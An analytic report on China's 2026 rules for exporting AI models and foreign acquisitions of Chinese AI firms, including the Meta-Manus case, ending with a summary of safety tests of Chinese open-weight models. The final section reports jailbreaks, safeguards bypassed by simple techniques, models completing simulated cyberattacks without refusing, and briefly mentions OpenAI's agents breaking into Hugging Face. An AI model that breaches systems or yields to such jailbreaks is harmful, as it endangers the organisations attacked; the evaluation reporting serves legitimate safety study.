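The exporter submits the form through MOFCOM's online system, with details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. It can put several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time, but should otherwise register them separately. According to ChinaTalk, the form also includes the technology's secrecy grade. The announcement sets no waiting period and gives officials no explicit power to refuse a registration. It also does not exclude from registration the 14 technologies that the ministries propose to ban. For now, a company could in principle register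 and export one of these, unless the current catalogue or another law forbids it.

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. This is easy for a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, but a company whose model ranks 9th in one ranking and 14th in another has to guess. A cautious company will register, because doing so takes little more than an afternoon and reveals only some confidential information. MOFCOM may therefore receive many registrations for models that the final catalogue will not cover, but few from companies that want to avoid attention.

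The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Suppose a developer signed a contract in 2025 to send a foreign customer a new version of its weights every six months for three years. The developer does not have to register the versions it has already delivered, but it probably has to register the next one. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check their existing contracts for outstanding deliveries and permissions.

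The rules are less clear on whether a company must register when it copies a model to its own servers abroad. The company still owns the model and does not need to license it to itself. But the second trigger in MOFCOM's announcement refers to use abroad without requiring the user to be foreign, so an official could apply it to the company's own overseas branch. Akin reads the trigger as covering use by an entity outside China and considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled.

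Open release also fits the triggers awkwardly, because a public licence allows people abroad to use the technology but the developer cannot name the recipient or the purpose. Still, at least one company seems to have registered an open release within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, which IT之家 identifies as a social media account of the state broadcaster China Media Group, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and had completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". The account did not name the models or say which company had done what.

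The account is close to the state and aimed to calm fears that China was closing off AI exports, so it would probably not have mentioned a company that ran into trouble. Two easy registrations by famous companies also reveal little about how officials would treat a smaller company or a more dangerous model. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek, so the registration did not open foreign markets to it. The episode still suggests that an open release can be registered quickly and that the companies preferred not to test the limits of the duty to register.

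Yuyuan Tantian also quotes two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft. They said that officials had repeatedly adjusted some of the AI entries since an early version a few months before, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers said companies now mostly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

### The ordinary licence

The ordinary procedure dates from 2001, long before anyone wanted to export a large language model. It comes from the regulations on technology trade, whose 2020 version Jincheng Tongda & Neal still cite as the current one. An exporter of restricted technology has to go through two rounds:

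1. It applies to export the technology, and the commerce and science authorities have 30 working days to decide. If they agree, the exporter receives a letter of intent. Only then may it negotiate the substance of the deal and sign a contract.
2. It submits the signed contract with a list of the technical material it will send. The commerce authority checks that the contract is genuine and has 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the authority issues the licence.

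The two rounds add up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, plus the time the parties need to negotiate. If the technology also needs a secrecy review, separate rules apply and the wait may be longer. Nine weeks is a short delay for a solar factory that takes years to build, but it is more than a third of the time between releases for a developer that brings out a major model every six months.

Provincial offices handle much of the review. Under measures that the two ministries issued in 2009, an exporter applies to its province's commerce department, which reviews the trade side while the province's science department reviews the technology. In 2020, for example, ByteDance applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for permission to export TikTok's algorithm. DeepSeek would apply in Zhejiang and MiniMax in Shanghai. Local officials have an interest in the success of leading companies in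 their area, so some provinces might approve exports more readily than others. But the central ministries will probably want the final say on models this prominent.

The procedure also depends on having a buyer and a contract. An open release has neither, so the ministries cannot simply speed up the existing steps for an automatic licence. They have to replace the contract with something else, perhaps a digital fingerprint of the exact file, the text of the public licence and a declaration about the training data.

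A company that exports without a licence risks prosecution, for example for smuggling or illegal business operations. In less serious cases, the regulations allow MOFCOM to give a warning, confiscate the illegal income and impose a fine of one to five times that income. The income-based penalties work against a company that secretly sells model weights, but work badly against one that publishes them for free, because it has no income to confiscate or base a fine on, although other laws may fill this gap.

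Penalties for individuals may deter people more. In July 2026 the State Council issued rules, in force since 15 September, that let MOFCOM and other authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export control or technology trade rules. According to a legal commentary reproduced by Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, officials can impose a ban if the breach could endanger China's industrial or technological security, even if it has done no harm. The commentary also notes that these bans have no maximum length, while exit bans for other offences under the same rules last between six months and three years. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except in cases that involve national security or a criminal investigation, which could include many AI cases.

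China used exit bans over AI months before the new rules. OhmyNews reports that the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, in March 2026 and then barred both from leaving the country.

### Enforcement

Customs officers cannot stop model weights at a port as they can a tunnel-boring machine, because an employee can send the weights over an encrypted connection or carry them through an airport on a hard drive. A company that monitors its own network can notice an upload of several terabytes, but outside the company the upload looks much like any other large transfer of encrypted data.

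The state usually enforces technology licences through paperwork that exporters complete for other purposes. In its comments on solar technology, MOFCOM says that exporters must show the licence when they deal with banks, the tax office and customs. When a foreign customer sends money to China to pay for model weights, the bank can ask what the money is for. But this check does not catch open releases, thefts or transfers within a company, which need not involve a payment.

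Once a licensed copy is abroad, the Chinese authorities depend on the developer to supervise it. The contract can forbid the customer from passing on the weights and let the developer inspect the customer's machines. If an unauthorised copy turns up later, its fingerprint will match the original's only if nobody has altered the file. A little retraining changes the fingerprint but leaves the model behaving much as before. The developer could hide slightly different marks in each customer's copy to trace a leak. It might then know which customer to sue, but the leaked copy would still work.

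**Staff.** An engineer who moves to a foreign laboratory may carry no files but still remember how to keep a training run stable on 10,000 chips. The regulations cover technical services, so a Chinese company that sends an engineer abroad to teach a foreign partner may need a licence for what she teaches. The commentary from Shenzhen recommends that companies approve such trips beforehand and keep records of training sessions and the technical material delivered. The rules are much harder to apply to an engineer who resigns and takes a new job. Officials would have to separate the listed technology from her general skill, and they would rarely learn what she told her new colleagues. An exit ban would keep her in China, but officials can impose one only after an earlier breach, and it does not stop her from explaining the method in a video call.

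**Company groups.** Many Chinese developers have subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, and their engineers often work on shared code. If an engineer in Singapore downloads a restricted model's training code from a server in Hangzhou, the code has left China even though it stays within the group. Requiring registration or a licence for every download would halt work. Officials could instead license a whole project, or treat it as joint research and grant an automatic licence. Companies could also let foreign staff view the code on a server in China without downloading it, but staff can learn from code they read, so this might still count as an export.

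A rival can also use **distillation**, training its own model on the answers it gets through the API, without breaking any export rule. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens in total, would cost 6,000 dollars at an assumed price of three dollars per million tokens. The rival gains some of the original's skill, especially on the tasks it asked about, but does not get the original's weights, architecture or training code. It also needs a decent model of its own to start from.

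MOFCOM's exemption for API access sets no limit on how many answers a customer may collect or what it may do with them, so the developer has to protect itself. It can forbid customers to train on the model's answers, limit how much each account may use, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and block suspicious accounts. A determined rival can still spread its questions over hundreds of accounts, and it is difficult to prove afterwards that it trained on the answers, as the dispute between Anthropic and Moonshot shows. These precautions are mostly pointless for a model with public weights, because a rival can download the model and run it on its own machines, where the developer cannot count the requests.

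Beijing could require developers to identify foreign customers who buy a lot of access and to report unusual patterns of use. But a company that translates millions of documents or runs a busy customer service line also sends a huge number of requests, so a developer could mistake the customers it most wants to keep for rivals collecting training data.

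## Limits on foreign investment and foreign ownership

A foreign company can try to license a Chinese developer's unpublished code and methods one by one, or it can acquire them by buying the developer, which may not involve any export at the time of the sale. China therefore reviews foreign investments as well as exports, and in April 2026 the NDRC used its power to review investments to undo a purchase by Meta.

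### How foreign money reaches a developer

The simplest way for foreigners to invest in a Chinese start-up is to buy shares in the mainland company. But many start-ups prefer to set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands or Singapore, where foreign investors know the law and can sell their shares more easily. The holding company then owns the Chinese business or, where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, controls it through contracts. ByteDance's ultimate parent is a Cayman company, as a Chinese disputes lawyer notes in an analysis for Chambers, a legal directory.

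Venture funds usually invest through a holding company of this kind. The pension funds and universities that supply the money have no say in the developer, but the fund's manager may take a seat on its board. The developer may later sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, as Z.ai and MiniMax did in January 2026. Z.ai listed its mainland company, while MiniMax listed a Cayman company, an arrangement that bankers call a "red chip".

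| Route | Control | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stake in the mainland company | Depends on the votes and vetoes that come with it | Little, unless the investor also signs a technical agreement |
| Stake in an offshore holding company | The same, but over a company that may hold only contracts with the Chinese business | The same |
| Venture fund | Some for the manager, none for the fund's backers | Plans and budgets through a board seat, rarely code |
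| Shares bought in Hong Kong | None for an ordinary shareholder | Only what the company publishes |
| Outright purchase | Full | Everything the company has, including its staff |

China's security review of foreign investment, led jointly by the NDRC and MOFCOM, depends mainly on whether the investor has control. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the rules define control broadly. An investor has control if it holds more than half the shares, or if it holds fewer but its votes give it material influence over the board or the shareholders. It also has control if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way, so an investor with 10 per cent of the shares and a veto over the budget might have control.

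An investor must file before it takes control of a business in one of the listed sectors, which include key technologies and important internet products. Officials then have up to 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review. The three stages can take 21 weeks in total, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. The rules also cover shares bought on a stock exchange if the purchase affects national security.

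A foreign investor's control over a developer is an imperfect guide to how much it learns from the developer. A foreign company with a 5 per cent stake and a joint research agreement may learn far more about the developer's training methods than a majority owner that sees only the financial accounts. The 5 per cent investor might never have to file for investment review, in which case China would have to rely on its export rules to protect those methods.

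### The Manus case

Manus makes an AI agent that does market research, coding and data analysis. Its founder, Xiao Hong, started Beijing Butterfly Effect in April 2022, and engineers there built an early version of the agent. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed in about 2023. The agent came out in March 2025. That spring, the American venture firm Benchmark led a US$75 million funding round and put one of its partners on the board.

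In July 2025, Manus shut its offices in China, laid off dozens of people and moved to Singapore without seeking approval from Chinese regulators, according to people quoted in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By December it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, which relies on a New York Times report, says instead that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. The difference matters because China can much more easily claim authority over a company that still has engineers in the country.

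On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press estimates put at US$2 billion to US$2.5 billion. Reports differ on whether Meta completed the purchase within days or weeks.

The legal steps against the deal were:

- **8 January 2026.** MOFCOM said that it would assess the purchase under the laws on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. The lawyer writing for Chambers stresses that these were possible grounds and that no authority has publicly found a breach of any of them. The export catalogue then in force was a weak basis. Its entry on interactive AI covered only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.
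- **March 2026.** Regulators summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Accounts of the exit bans that followed differ. Five of Reuters's sources confirmed them, the Wall Street Journal described advice rather than a formal ban, and on 2 April MOFCOM said it was not aware of the matter. The authorities have not given a legal basis.
- **27 April 2026.** The NDRC's security review office prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to cancel it, according to CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026). The National Security Law provides for such reviews, and the 2021 measures on foreign investment let officials ban a deal and, if the parties have already completed it, make them restore the earlier position.

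The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so nobody can appeal it or challenge it in court. The NDRC gave no reasons. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) describes a one-line notice, which did not name Meta, according to Business Standard.

The case for Chinese jurisdiction is weaker than the order suggests. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China, and here an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The Chambers analysis suggests how the law might still apply. The law also covers "indirect" investment, and the NDRC referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in any company. Officials may have seen the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as stages in the history of one Chinese business. The analysis presents this as a plausible reconstruction, since the NDRC has not explained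 its reasoning. Zhou, a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe, interprets the case similarly and thinks Chinese regulators look at where the technology, people and data come from.

That reasoning leaves it unclear when a company stops being Chinese. Manus had left China about five months before it announced the sale. A company that left five years ago and has since rewritten all its code would have a better argument, but neither the law nor the order sets a date after which it is safe.

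The NDRC could have chosen a milder measure than a ban. A buyer can change its plan during the review, and officials can attach conditions. The lawyer in Chambers thinks a ban usually follows failed talks, although nothing public shows whether such talks took place here. Conditions would have been hard to write in any case. Zhou says Manus's value lay in its algorithms, system design and way of combining several models, mostly developed in China. Meta would have had little reason to buy the company without them.

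Undoing the deal was difficult. Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices by April. Meta had also built Manus's technology into some of its own products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The article cites a person briefed on the NDRC's thinking, who told the Financial Times that because a completed purchase is so hard to reverse, the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a bargaining chip before a summit between Trump and Xi.

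Meta and Manus nevertheless took major steps to reverse the deal. By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with the start-up (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta to comply with regulators and that some of them might lose data (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal. That Manus operates independently does not show who owns its shares. In April the Financial Times had mentioned a sale to a new buyer or back to the former investors.

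China cannot make a Singapore court reverse a share sale, so the order depended on pressure on the founders and Meta. The founders were reportedly unable to leave China, and Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese companies that want customers abroad. A buyer with no business in China might have ignored the order if the founders had also stayed outside the country.

### The 2026 regulation on outbound investment

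Premier Li Qiang signed the new rules on overseas transactions on 5 May as State Council Order 837. The government released the text on 1 June, the same day Xinhua carried the official explanation, and the rules took effect on 1 July. Reports date the rules to May, June or July depending on which of these events they use.

The order took more than a year to draft, and the State Council had put the subject on its legislative plan for 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, which includes an unofficial translation. The Manus case may have influenced the final wording, but it did not prompt the order.

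Order 837 applies to Chinese residents as well as companies, so it can cover a founder personally. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) thinks it could even cover a founder with a foreign passport who has to spend time in China to run the business. Three of its provisions matter most for AI:

- Article 13 forbids investors to move banned technology abroad, or restricted technology without permission. It also applies when they do so by sending engineers overseas, guiding a foreign team remotely or running training courses.
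- Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investments and for the transfer or disposal of the assets involved.
- Article 28 lets the authorities order a divestment after a deal has closed.

Article 15 addresses the weak point in the Manus case. To stop Meta, the NDRC had to treat the purchase of a Singapore company as an investment in China. Under Order 837, it could focus on the Chinese founder instead. Setting up the Singapore company and giving it technology could count as his outbound investment, and selling the company to Meta could count as disposing of that investment. The authorities would not need to show that any of the business remained in China.

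Mayer Brown notes that the review has no published procedure or thresholds yet. It is also unclear how the order treats companies that founders had already set up abroad. Pillsbury, an American law firm, says this depends on further rules. Companies like Manus that moved abroad in 2024 or 2025 therefore cannot tell whether a sale needs a review.

The fines probably won't deter many founders. They range from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the amount invested, or US$2 million to US$20 million on an investment of US$2 billion. If a founder starts a Singapore company with US$10,000 in cash, a fine based on that sum would be at most US$100. Officials could try to value the technology too, but an early start-up's code is hard to price. The order's more serious penalties are confiscation of illegal gains, forced sale and a ban on further outbound investment for up to three years.

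Enforcement also has a gap. Geopolitechs describes banks as gatekeepers because they register the foreign exchange for outbound investments and check whether the transaction is genuine. But a team that takes its code abroad and raises money there may never send a payment out of China for a bank to check.

### When a change of owner counts as an export

Announcement 48, the October draft, uses export control to address the same problem. Since 16 October, exporters must register when a foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of a listed technology in China, even if the technology itself does not move.

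If an American company buys control of a Cayman holding company that owns a developer in Hangzhou, the developer's actual controller becomes American, even though the code stays on the same servers and the same engineers work on it. The change has to go on the register. A sale signed in September and planned to close in December would probably have to go on it too, as an unfinished export.

According to ChinaTalk, this part of the announcement in effect writes the Manus case into export law. Once the catalogue is final, similar deals would need an export licence, and moving abroad would not exempt a company. This seems right for a company that keeps engineers, servers or patents in China, but less certain for one that has moved everything. MOFCOM refers to the owner or controller of technology *in China*, and a Singapore company could argue that its technology left long ago. Officials might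 reply that the technology still counts as Chinese because of its origin, or that moving it to Singapore was itself an export. The second argument would be harder to make if the company left before October 2026, because neither the register nor the new entries existed yet.

The term "actual controller" could also cause disputes. Founders of Chinese technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, so foreign funds can own most of a company without controlling it. A new funding round that reduced the founder's votes might count as a transfer of control, even if the new investor bought only a small stake. A founder who settled abroad might count as a foreign party without selling anything. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the new rules may directly affect investments and mergers involving core technology.

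Registration at least gives MOFCOM advance notice of a sale. MOFCOM announced its assessment of Meta's purchase of Manus after the deal had closed. If the deal had been registered before then, the NDRC could have opened a security review while the two companies were still separate.

A licence would be more disruptive, because negotiations could not start until a letter of intent was issued, and that delay is impractical when several bidders are competing for a company and want an answer within a week. However, the licence would apply only to technology that meets the catalogue's thresholds. An agent company whose technology falls below them could be sold without a licence, and the NDRC would have to rely on the security review, which has no technical thresholds.

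### Who may fund Chinese AI start-ups

The funding rule that one of Reuters's sources mentioned in July is not in Announcement 48, but a similar measure may already have existed informally. IBTimes UK wrote after the Manus order that Beijing had told several companies, including Moonshot, ByteDance and StepFun, another model developer, to get government approval before taking American capital. The claim is second-hand, from the financial site Investing, and no text of the directives supports it. If the claim is correct, officials may have been discussing in the summer whether to turn case-by-case instructions into a general rule.

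The securities regulator has tightened its approach to red chips, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). If a developer can list only its mainland company, investors who already hold shares in its offshore parent have to exchange them for mainland shares, which may bring taxes and restrictions on taking the proceeds out of China. Foreigners can still buy shares in the mainland company if it lists on the Hong Kong exchange.

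China remains open to foreign investment in general. In June 2025 it introduced a 10 per cent tax credit for foreign investors who reinvest their profits in industries it wants to encourage, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). The restrictions apply to a few fields where officials think ownership brings access to something they would not sell.

### American limits on the same investors

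The US government restricts some of the same investments, but for the opposite reason, as it worries that American money and expertise will help China build better AI. Zhou notes that the US Treasury's rule on outbound investment, in effect since January 2025, covers semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems.

The Treasury's rules for AI depend partly on training compute. Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of a model meant for military or mass surveillance use. They must notify the Treasury of an investment if the model took more than 10²³ operations. A model with seven billion parameters passes that threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens of training, so the notification requirement covers most serious language model developers. The ban covers far fewer, but by Epoch AI's estimates it includes the developers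 of the largest Chinese models.

In December 2025 Congress gave these limits a statutory basis and allowed the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations. The deadline falls in March 2027, so the thresholds and exceptions of the 2025 rule could still change.

Under two of those exceptions, Americans may buy publicly traded shares, including shares in a developer listed in Hong Kong, and may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if it no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. The second exception is much easier to meet for a company with its headquarters in Singapore. The 2025 American rule therefore banned a small venture stake in a frontier developer in Beijing but left room for purchases like Meta's, and China's NDRC then blocked Meta's purchase.

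The Chinese and American governments have left American investors mainly with ordinary shares on a stock exchange, which raise money for the developer but give investors almost no control and transfer almost no knowledge. Neither government planned this result, but each could accept it, because the Chinese developer gets capital without giving away its methods and the American investor gives it no advice. This does not help a start-up that is years away from a listing.

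Before the April order, a Chinese AI company could move to Singapore to avoid both the American limits on investing in such companies and the Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad, as Business Standard reports Manus did. A founder who moves now may satisfy American investors but still be unable to sell the company. Investors from the Gulf, Europe or Japan could replace some of the missing American money, because the Treasury's rule does not apply to them and the directives that IBTimes UK describes concern only American capital. They would still need to pass the Chinese review to buy a company outright.

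Mayer Brown warns that a foreign company could face Chinese countermeasures under Order 837 for complying with another country's restrictions on Chinese investors or investments. It is unknown whether Beijing would use this power against an American fund that sold its stake because of the Treasury's rule. Doing so would probably discourage other foreign funds from investing.

### What a blocked purchase keeps at home

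A ban on foreign purchases of AI developers protects only what a buyer could not get another way. In October 2026, a foreign company could download the weights of GLM-5.3 without buying its developer, Z.ai. Buying Z.ai would also give it the training code, the prepared data, the record of failed experiments and the people who know why they failed, all of which would help it build the next model faster. If a developer keeps its best model private, the ban also protects that model's weights.

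Staff are harder to keep than files, because a foreign laboratory that cannot buy a start-up can still offer jobs to its best engineers, who would take most of what they know with them. The Straits Times has reported wider travel curbs on top AI staff at private companies, which suggests that officials do not expect ownership rules alone to stop people from leaving.

China's gain in the Manus case was limited. The company had already left China, and Meta had spent several months with Manus's staff in its offices and Manus's technology in its products. The order ended Meta's control and any further exchange, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned. Manus became an independent company again, but that did not bring it back to Beijing. China would gain more from deterring other founders from attempting such deals, though it is impossible to count the deals deterred.

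The cost falls first on investors and founders, who need a way to sell their shares. Unconfirmed press reports valued Manus at US$500 million in spring 2025. If that figure included the new investment of US$75 million, the investors bought 15 per cent of the company. At a price of US$2 billion, that share would have been worth US$300 million about eight months later, four times what they paid. Venture funds lose money on most start-ups and depend on a few large gains like this one. If they expect Beijing to block such sales, they will offer less for the next company or not invest at all.

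Bloomberg Law predicted on the day of the order that it would have a chilling effect on Chinese AI. It may well have done so, but a fall in foreign funding after April would be hard to attribute to the order alone, because the American investment rule, the chip shortage and investors' changing enthusiasm for AI also affect these deals.

The Chambers analysis defends the order as protection for an industry that provides founders with cheap engineers, good infrastructure and low electricity prices, since some founders then sell what they build to an American giant. It also suggests that giants sometimes buy a promising company to remove a competitor. This is a fair concern that Western competition authorities share, but it justifies stopping some buyers, not foreign buyers in general, and it assumes that founders will keep starting companies in China.

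Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba quoted by IBTimes UK, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China." An ambitious founder could therefore decide to start in Singapore or California, and China would then lose both the company and any power to review its sale. Ben Chester Cheong, quoted by Business Standard, expects a smaller effect. He thinks companies will still move to Singapore but will have to meet a higher standard of compliance.

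The balance between protecting technology and preserving funding probably differs by company. Large model developers have the most unpublished knowledge to protect and the least need for foreign buyers, since Chinese technology groups, state funds and stock market investors will all finance them. DeepSeek trained R1 with money from its founder's hedge fund. A small company that builds agents on other people's models has fewer secrets of national importance and fewer alternatives to a foreign sale. If the NDRC treats both alike, it will do the most damage to the funding of these small companies, which have the least to protect. It could reduce that damage by announcing which technologies make a foreign purchase unacceptable and how long after a company moves abroad it will still intervene.

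## Would the limits make advanced AI safer?

Limits on Chinese models could keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, or at least give everyone else time to prepare. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns hacking, with a little on biology. It suggests that a well-targeted limit could delay the spread of these abilities by some months, but the October draft would do very little to delay their spread through open release, where the risk is greatest.

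### The case for holding weights back

Once a developer publishes a model, nobody can recall it, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse or fix weak safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards trained into it.

An ability that is tolerable in a model offered through an API may be dangerous in one whose weights can be downloaded. For example, if a model can turn a browser flaw into a working attack, a criminal using it through an API has to get past the developer's filters every time, and the developer can close the account. With the weights, the criminal has to defeat the safeguards only once and can then run the model as much as their hardware allows.

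Closed models can be jailbroken too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But xAI and Google can fix their models after such a finding.

There is some evidence of harm. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. That does not show whether the hackers needed the model's weights, or whether they could have succeeded with another model.

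### The case for leaving them open

AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on a model that nobody else can change or switch off. Some safety research requires access to the weights.

Defenders use these models as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, The Next Web reports. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Unlike Hugging Face, most organisations that criminals attack have no engineers who can deploy a large model in an emergency.

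The other argument for openness is that secrecy can hide weak safety work, and Chinese developers already publish very little of theirs. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine at or before launch. With so few published results, outsiders depend heavily on doing their own tests. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so these figures do not show that the Chinese companies are worse.

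Open weights make those tests much easier. American government testers downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. When British and American testers examined Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had published the weights, they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The same bodies have also tested closed American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, but that requires the developer's help. To have their unpublished models tested this way, Chinese companies would have to give foreign governments similar access, and Beijing might well object.

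### What testers found in 2026

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with American closed models in July. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, including web attacks and code-breaking, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. The second test, The Last Ones, simulated a company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

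The headline figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's ability. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so even a complete success would not show that a model could break into a well-run company. However, AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are.

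Price may matter as much to an attacker as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one run on the network cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.5 and 1.19 dollars with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it cannot do one of the steps at all.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result on hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and also tested the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when they asked it, without malicious framing, to develop attacks on ten known software flaws. The safeguards seem to respond much more to how a request sounds than to what the answer could do. Consistent with this, GLM-5.2 refused none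 of SaferAI's hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. It also refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. These refusal results are worrying, but they are weak evidence about the risk of biological weapons. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. To learn whether the model would help someone make a pathogen, testers would need at least to check the answers, and preferably to watch people try to use them for harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty.

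CAISI's safeguard results are also only a lower bound on the risk. The testers tried to get around the safeguards using only prompts, but a determined user with a copy of the model can also alter its weights.

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a full attack. K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.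 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes give K3's overall hacking score a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's output, may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American developers block most of their models' answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained on those models' output would learn little about it. This is speculation, and Moonshot denies relying on distillation. If the explanation is correct, the filters on American models also slow the spread of hacking ability to Chinese models, at least until a Chinese company trains for it directly.

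Z.ai did something close to that within weeks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with more training, and its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*. The table gives the ExploitBench scores.

| Model | Weights | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* card |
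| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |

The testers used different software and settings, so small gaps between rows are not meaningful. The score also gives credit for partial progress. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, counting only complete attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). These results are too close to say that either model is better. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's restricted model from April, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and Z.ai itself puts Mythos 5 at 78 per cent on the benchmark. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with the best American models of the spring but still trailed those of the summer.

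The figures for complete attacks come from Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic chose the techniques and knows its own defences, so the comparison may slightly favour Claude. But independent tests also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks and did not refuse them. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the security research firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once and refused none. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the long attacks in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2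 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The GLM-5.3 result doesn't show how often the model failed at the three attacks it completed, which would matter to an attacker with only one chance.

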